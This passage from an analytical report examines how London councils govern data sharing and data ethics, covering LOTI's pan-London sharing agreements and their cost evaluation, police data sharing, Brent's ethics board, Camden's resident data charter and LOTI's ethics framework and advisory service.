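The third measure has had the most visible results. An organisation such as the Metropolitan Police (the Met) used to go through 33 approval processes to share one kind of data across London. Some agreements took years and were due for review as soon as they were complete, while arguments about structure and branding delayed or ended others, according to LOTI's *How did the Pan-London DSA project come to be?*

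IGfL began using working groups in late 2020. Typically, about five information governance officers and five practitioners, such as social workers or housing officers, draft an agreement, and every other council then decides whether to sign it. The first agreement, on protecting children, took three months. *How good information governance allows big things to happen in London*, by Tom Rintoul, reports that a later one covered 30 boroughs and took 45 days from concept to signing. Rintoul is a director at Social Finance, a non-profit that worked on the project, so he is not a neutral source, though the dates of an agreement are easy to check.

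The groups fill in a shared template and may not change its standard text, because all the parties have already accepted it. LOTI's *Guide to pan-London DSA template* tells the groups to explain each party's purpose, share only the data needed and describe who can see it. When the Met is a party, an officer or official at commander or director level must take responsibility for the risks, and the force carries out its own DPIA.

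LOTI admits that volunteers for the groups were sometimes hard to find, some participants lacked knowledge, leading the work took a lot of time, and progress slowed when nobody was coordinating it. Victoria Blyth therefore became the first pan-London information governance lead in October 2022.

The post cost £115,210 in 2024–25 and £123,982 in 2025–26, according to *PCD 1618 Pan-London Information Governance Lead*, a decision by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC). MOPAC, the Met and London Councils split the cost equally, so policing bodies pay two-thirds. The decision gives £113,630 for 2026–27, which looks like a misprint for £133,630, because each of the three funders is due to pay £44,543.

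By January 2024 the councils and their partners had signed 20 pan-London agreements, and three more were in progress. When MOPAC extended the funding, it credited the lead with establishing 33 agreements involving the Met. The two totals may be counts of different things, and neither shows how many agreements are in force now or how often staff rely on them.

### What the 2024 evaluation measured

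The GLA's evaluation combined a survey with eight interviews. Thirty-one people from 18 member boroughs answered the survey, but nobody from seven others did. The interviewees were six senior digital leaders in boroughs, Copeland, and a founder of LOTI. This design can show what engaged members think of LOTI, but not what residents think or what would have happened without it.

Of the survey respondents, 71% had used something the agreements project had produced, and one said it had been especially useful during Covid. Half had used LOTI's data ethics service.

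The GLA also estimated that the working groups saved £1.4 million. It put the cost of the 20 agreements at £521,427, or £26,071 each, including staff time, the lead's salary and the Gateway licence. It assumed that without the groups, only 13 of the 20 would have gone ahead, and that all 33 authorities would have negotiated each of those separately with the other organisation, at a combined cost of £149,655 per agreement.

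Nobody had recorded the staff time, so these figures depend on the expert opinion of the pan-London lead, whose own post was part of what the GLA was assessing, though an experienced borough officer checked the estimates. The GLA also seems to have added incorrectly. Its entries for a working group total 74.75 days of staff time, not the 61.25 it used, and correcting this would add about £3,500 to the cost of each agreement.

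Even with the mistake corrected, the working groups are still cheaper unless the old method needed less than about 30% of the staff time that the GLA assumed. Boroughs would surely have copied from one another somewhat, but probably not enough to save 70% of the work.

A bigger weakness is that the GLA counted signed agreements, not the data actually shared or the people it helped. The April 2020 school meals agreement would have counted as a success on this measure. The evaluators acknowledged LOTI had not tracked outcomes for Londoners. They thought the project had probably also reduced ethical risks, but nobody had collected information on this.

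Signing agreements faster has not removed the other obstacles. Martine Wauben, the GLA's head of data for London, wrote in *Local data sharing* (2025) that some great projects still fail because organisations cannot share the data they need. Wauben listed old computer systems, a lack of skilled staff, and agreements too restrictive to include the charities and companies that deliver many services. Those restrictions are partly a safeguard, because a resident who gave information to a council may not want a contractor to have it, even if the contractor would find it useful.

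### Sharing with the police

Councils can share data faster without sharing it in ways that residents accept, and this matters most when the police receive it. A teenager who thinks the police will see what he tells a council youth worker may stop talking to her. The timeline in LOTI's *Pan-London Data Sharing Agreements Project* includes a May 2021 agreement on the Met's Gangs Violence Matrix, a database of people the force linked to gangs. Another agreement covers Prevent, the government programme that aims to stop people being drawn into terrorism.

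People in these databases have little say, because public bodies don't generally rely on consent. Under LOTI's guide, officials also don't have to tell someone about the sharing if telling them could put a person at risk or prejudice an investigation, but they must record their reasons.

When organisations process sensitive data for law enforcement without consent, the law requires the processing to be "strictly necessary". The guide states in advance that the parties consider their sharing strictly necessary and see no less intrusive way to get the data. An official drafting a new agreement could easily adopt that conclusion without checking it, even though the guide separately requires each group to justify its sharing as proportionate.

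LOTI's main reply is that failing to share data also hurts people. In October 2020, the Greater London Authority and LOTI told a parliamentary committee in *Data Transparency and Accountability* that poor data sharing could mean failing to prevent serious harm to vulnerable people. This argument is strong in child protection, where few people would want a social worker to ask a violent parent's permission before contacting the police. It is weaker for a gangs database, where some of the people at risk of harm may be those the police have listed wrongly.

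The statement of intent that accompanied the six measures also promised to build public trust through "consistent and transparent methods". LOTI expects each party to publish its data sharing agreements, with redactions only in rare cases. Some councils do, including Barnet, which has published the agreement on licensing and a redacted one with police and health bodies on managing offenders.

However, BritainThinks concluded that publication builds less trust than notifying people directly. The school meals pilot did include a direct notice, at least for families who appeared to qualify, but someone whose record goes to the police may have only a general privacy notice on a website.

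Residents also seem to have had no part in writing these agreements. Barnet's licensing agreement names police, councils and London Councils as the drafters, and describes them as specialists in licensing, police procedures, information governance and law. LOTI's early workshops had recommended trying an ethics self-assessment from the UK Statistics Authority, but it did not become one of the six measures. LOTI has since supported ethics boards and consulted residents in other work. A working group could likewise show a draft to a panel of Londoners, including young people who have dealt with the police, before asking 33 authorities to sign.

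## LOTI's data ethics guidance and the help it gives councils

LOTI based its ethics recommendations for every borough on what it learned from helping two of them. Brent set up a board of officials and outside experts to advise on data projects, while Camden asked a panel of residents to write rules for the whole council.

### Brent's data ethics board

Brent created its board in 2021. According to Brent Council's *Brent Data and Insight Strategy 2023-27*, the members are senior council officers and outside experts in fields such as healthcare, law and data, and the chair is the Corporate Director of Resident Services. That director was also the council's chief information officer, so the board was not very independent of the people whose projects it reviewed.

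An officer with a new idea first completes a data protection impact assessment. If risks emerge, the officer works through an ethics tool from the Open Data Institute, and the board then reviews the project unless the risks are low or easy to reduce. The project team carries out the board's recommendations and reports back. Once the project's own leaders approve these actions, the work goes ahead.

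Brent aimed to put three cases a year before the board. That is few for a council with more than 160 software systems, though many would raise no difficult ethical question. The arrangement depends on staff noticing a risk.

The board is advisory and cannot stop a project. LOTI researcher Sam Nutt reviewed its first year in LOTI's *Learning from Brent’s Data Ethics Board*, using the board's minutes and interviews with project managers. He found that it had fulfilled its terms of reference. It had asked for one project to consult frontline staff about residents' views on joined-up databases. It had also recommended comparing AI-informed decisions with past decisions made without AI, which is a good test of whether a system is an improvement.

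However, the board did not hear what projects did with its advice, and Brent had published nothing about it on its own website. Nutt recommended that projects report back, and Brent's 2023 process includes that step. He also suggested Brent might want projects to answer to an appropriate manager. Letting project leaders approve their own response to the board only weakly meets that suggestion.

In 2025 the accountancy firm PwC audited how Brent governs AI and gave it a "Limited Assurance" rating, according to Brent Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Update* (2026). The council had no overall AI strategy, and its buying guidance did not cover matters such as testing for bias. Brent Council's *AI Strategic Risk Register* explains that services had adopted AI faster than the council could develop its controls. Brent accepted all the recommendations and planned to carry them out by 31 July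 2026. The audit covered the whole council, not the ethics board in particular, but a board that sees three cases a year clearly can't replace ordinary controls on everything else.

### Camden's data charter

Camden gave residents a say over its general rules. Nineteen of them met on three Saturdays in September and October 2021, according to Involve's *Developing a Data Charter with Residents*. Involve, a charity that specialises in public participation, ran the sessions. Camden chose the panel to match the borough's population in the 2011 census. The residents questioned experts on data and ethics. They also got a wider range of views from 42 interviews with other people in Camden, which made up for community meetings that the pandemic had disrupted.

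The council had also asked the public about real uses of data, such as linking NHS and social care records and deciding where to put charging points for electric cars, according to Camden Council's *Camden publishes Data Charter promising safer and ethical use of data*. The panel's task was to draft a charter, not to approve or refuse particular projects, so the result does not show which uses its members would have rejected. They agreed on seven principles:

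1. Be transparent, so that people can trust the council.
2. Provide oversight and hold the council to account.
3. Keep data safe and secure, and treat it ethically.
4. Use data for the public good and take care with residents' information.
5. Benefit everyone, and judge projects by their outcomes.
6. Explain clearly how the council uses residents' data.
7. Protect people's privacy and rights.

Few officials would disagree with any of these, and most could argue that their own project complied. Camden's promises when it adopted the charter in January 2022 are easier to check. It said it would hold a residents' panel every year and publish both data protection complaints and a register of its data sharing agreements, according to UKAuthority's *Camden Council adopts data charter*. Camden now includes ethical questions in its DPIAs and publishes the completed documents, which gives journalists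 and campaigners something specific to challenge.

A new panel of about 20 residents met in January 2023 to see how the council had applied the charter. Nutt attended one session and described it in LOTI's *How ordinary residents are creating Camden Council's Data Charter*. The residents examined four projects and found a possible flaw in how one of them collected data. They also wanted the council to share evaluations comparing how well automated and human processes worked. Their main complaint was poor communication, because none of them had fully realised what Camden was doing with data. The panel added a principle about clear and accessible information to the charter, which now has eight principles.

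Camden then replaced the annual panel with less formal events called Camden Talks. As of February 2026, the most recent was in July 2025, with about fifteen people who use adult social care, according to Camden Council's *The Council’s approach to the future use of Artificial Intelligence technology* (2026). Such meetings may attract people unwilling to give up three Saturdays, but fifteen users of one service cannot check how the council uses everyone's data.

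In *Our commitments to the Data Charter*, Camden Council still promises to hold a residents' panel before it decides to adopt any new technology or use of data. By February 2026 it was piloting ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, but its report to councillors on AI did not mention a panel on either. Camden could reply that a pilot comes before the decision to adopt.

Some panel members said taking part had increased their trust in the council. Nutt asked how that trust could spread from 20 people to a whole borough, and Camden has found this difficult. It received little feedback when it published case studies of its data use in 2021, according to Socitm's *Data charter and AI technologies*. The consultancy Icarus evaluated both panels, but its public summary, *Citizen’s Jury evaluation*, describes the methods and gives no results.

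### Seven principles, or five

LOTI drew on both boroughs for its capabilities framework, along with examples from Amsterdam, the NHS and the police. The framework has 16 recommendations in four groups: principles, resident engagement, governance and skills. LOTI had suggested in its draft that a council should pilot one recommendation from each group, because many of the ideas were new to local government.

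The framework proposed six principles: public value, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and safety. LOTI has since replaced them with seven, as it explains in *Identify shared moral principles that reflect your organisation’s and residents’ values*. Five come from the government's principles for regulating AI: safety and security, fairness, accountability, transparency (including being able to explain a system), and "contestability and redress", which means people can challenge a decision and have a mistake put right. LOTI kept privacy and added "creates positive social outcomes".

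LOTI made the change because public bodies already had too many competing lists of principles, and because it expected regulators to base their rules on the government's version. It considers the old and new principles extremely similar. The right to challenge a decision is the most useful addition, because a council can be open about a decision without giving anyone a way to reverse it.

LOTI's *Overview of Recommendations* is out of date and still advises councils to "adopt five universal principles". The inconsistency does little harm because the lists are so similar.

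More importantly, the framework's main page, which LOTI updated in December 2024, refers to 16 recommendations but lists only 15. The missing one, which appears in the overview, advises councils to ask residents about their values and expectations before making policies on new or divisive uses of data. LOTI may have meant to merge it into the recommendation on principles, whose title now mentions residents' values. But the text under that title mostly offers councils a ready-made list of seven principles. An official could adopt them all without speaking to any residents, whereas Camden involved its residents.

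LOTI added the principle about social outcomes because ethical rules often read as a list of things to avoid. LOTI argues that a council may sometimes have a duty to act, so failing to use technology "could be considered unethical". For example, if the boroughs in the free school meals pilot had never compared their records, children would have missed lunches, and no DPIA would have required anyone to justify that.

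This is a sound argument for considering the harm of doing nothing, but a weaker one for any particular technology, because a council might achieve the same result by sending a letter or hiring another social worker. Hackney's trial also had a worthy aim, and it failed. An official who appeals to this principle should therefore have evidence that the tool works better than the alternatives.

### What the framework asks councils to do

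LOTI wants councils to put their principles into both a data strategy and a separate AI policy for staff. It used to recommend only the strategy. A council could once roughly predict which data tools its officers would use, but now any officer might paste a resident's details into a free chatbot. The policy is also quicker to update than a strategy that lasts several years.

On resident engagement, LOTI says councils should tell people when they are subject to automated decisions, surveillance technology or other complex uses of data. Copeland had asked for much the same in 2018. LOTI also repeats his demands that public bodies share evaluations and hold suppliers to their own standards. The 16 recommendations leave out his test copy for auditors and his insurance scheme for people harmed by mistaken decisions. Under the new principle of redress, those people deserve a remedy, but LOTI does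 not explain who would pay for one.

The governance recommendations are the most practical. LOTI's process flow closely resembles Brent's because LOTI designed it for Brent. In *No Data without Data Ethics*, Saggar sets out a version that continues after the project begins, with staff monitoring the project for ethical risks and including ethics in the final evaluation. Continued monitoring matters for a system that seems harmless at first. A tool that summarises social workers' visits might pass every early check, then start leaving out important details after the supplier updates it.

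LOTI's *Establish a data ethics board* recommends a board that gives independent advice, includes local community organisations and publishes its members' names and minutes. Most boards only advise, though LOTI notes that some organisations let theirs halt especially harmful projects. LOTI says there are not enough experts for every council to have a board, so it proposes one that all of London could share. Only one in ten councils has a data ethics board and 14% have one for AI, according to Local Government Association research reported in Peters's *Calls for AI ethics and data ethics boards*.

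LOTI advises teams to plan for appeals while designing a project. *Create simple appeal and recourse mechanisms for residents to challenge data-related decisions* uses the example of software that assesses CVs. An applicant it wrongly rejects needs a quick appeal, because winning after the interviews have finished is not much use. The law already requires part of this for significant automated decisions. LOTI cites European Commission guidance here rather than a council with a good appeal route, so boroughs have little to copy.

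LOTI's *Ensure suppliers meet data ethics principles and transparency standards* also advises councils to hold suppliers to the councils' own standards and to make sure residents know when a company holds their data. It reports that Amsterdam requires this of companies that sell it algorithms. LOTI then published a guide to buying AI in April 2025, but does not list it among the resources on its main AI page, *Responsible AI*. Four months after the guide came out, PwC found that Brent had not adapted its own buying guidance for AI. Brent has been working on an addendum, which it intends to align with government standards.

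The skills recommendations include training, writing ethics into job descriptions and hiring a dedicated data ethicist. But Nutt told Wray (2022), in *London's first Data Ethicist appointed*, that councils should not delegate ethics to one person, though a dedicated role might become worthwhile as their use of data grows more complex.

The UK Government published an updated *Data and AI Ethics Framework* in December 2025. It is meant to connect broad principles with practical actions, and it complements existing tools such as the national transparency standard. LOTI's framework deals more with how to organise a council, including whom to hire, what a board should do and how residents can appeal. The two therefore work well together, but LOTI last revised its framework a year before the government's update, so officials who start with LOTI's advice should check that they are using the current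 national version.

### The London Data Ethics Service

LOTI launched the London Data Ethics Service in October 2022 to help boroughs put the recommendations into practice. It offers three kinds of help, according to LOTI's *London Data Ethics Service* (2022):

- **Project facilitation:** LOTI runs a half-day workshop with a team, recommends changes to its project and shares the lessons with other councils.
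- **Organisational development:** LOTI helps a borough to adopt the framework's recommendations, for example by setting up an ethics board.
- **Policy and research:** LOTI works with partners on guidance that all of London can use.

Nutt became the service's part-time data ethicist after LOTI paid for him and his colleague Jay Saggar to train in data ethics. He previously worked for the European Commission and an OECD body that studies innovation in government. At LOTI he has also worked with the AI company Faculty to research where councils could use AI in housing and adult social care. Understanding what councils want from AI may improve his ethical advice, but it also means he is both looking for opportunities to use AI and advising on when to hold back.

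The service still appears to be active. LOTI marks the wider project as "Live" in *Data Ethics* and still invites members to ask for help. Its May 2026 legal report shows that the research continues. There is less evidence about the workshops, because LOTI's page on the service does not list the projects it has advised.

There seems to be no published evaluation of the service. The GLA's 2024 survey measured how many respondents had used it, but not whether its advice changed a project. LOTI could find out fairly easily by publishing a short note of its recommendations after each workshop, then asking the team six months later what it had done.

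### Principles without enough people

Critics, including ai@cam in March 2026, have argued that councils lack capacity more than principles. Gloucestershire County Council's experience supports this. The council uses the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, which LOTI recommends, but worries about the extra work led it to start with a six-month trial by a small group of analysts. The trial convinced senior leaders that the canvas improved the council's research and data dashboards, according to the Local Government Association's *Ethical data stewardship at Gloucestershire County Council*.

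The council also talked to children in care and care leavers about a project on stable placements. They pointed out that the data often focused on bad experiences, and analysts changed it to give a fuller picture of their lives. The council is reporting its own success, but the change is specific, and a legal check would probably not have produced it.

Gloucestershire found that progress can slow when ethics is a small part of someone's wider job, and it recommends a named lead with protected time. LOTI's service gives boroughs expertise that few could afford alone, but it cannot give each of them much time. LOTI created the ethicist role as part-time, and even a full-time ethicist working 220 days would have fewer than eight days a year for each of its 28 member boroughs.

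Shared posts can work better when the postholder does a job that each council would otherwise have to do itself, as the pan-London information governance lead does. Ethical advice is harder to share this way because someone in the borough still has to notice the problem, bring it to LOTI and persuade a manager to change the project.

A shared ethics board for London would have the same limitation. It would make scarce experts available to more councils, but each council would still need staff to prepare cases and act on the advice. Brent has had outside experts on its board since 2021, but its risk register still lists limited staff capability as one cause of the gaps auditors found in 2025.
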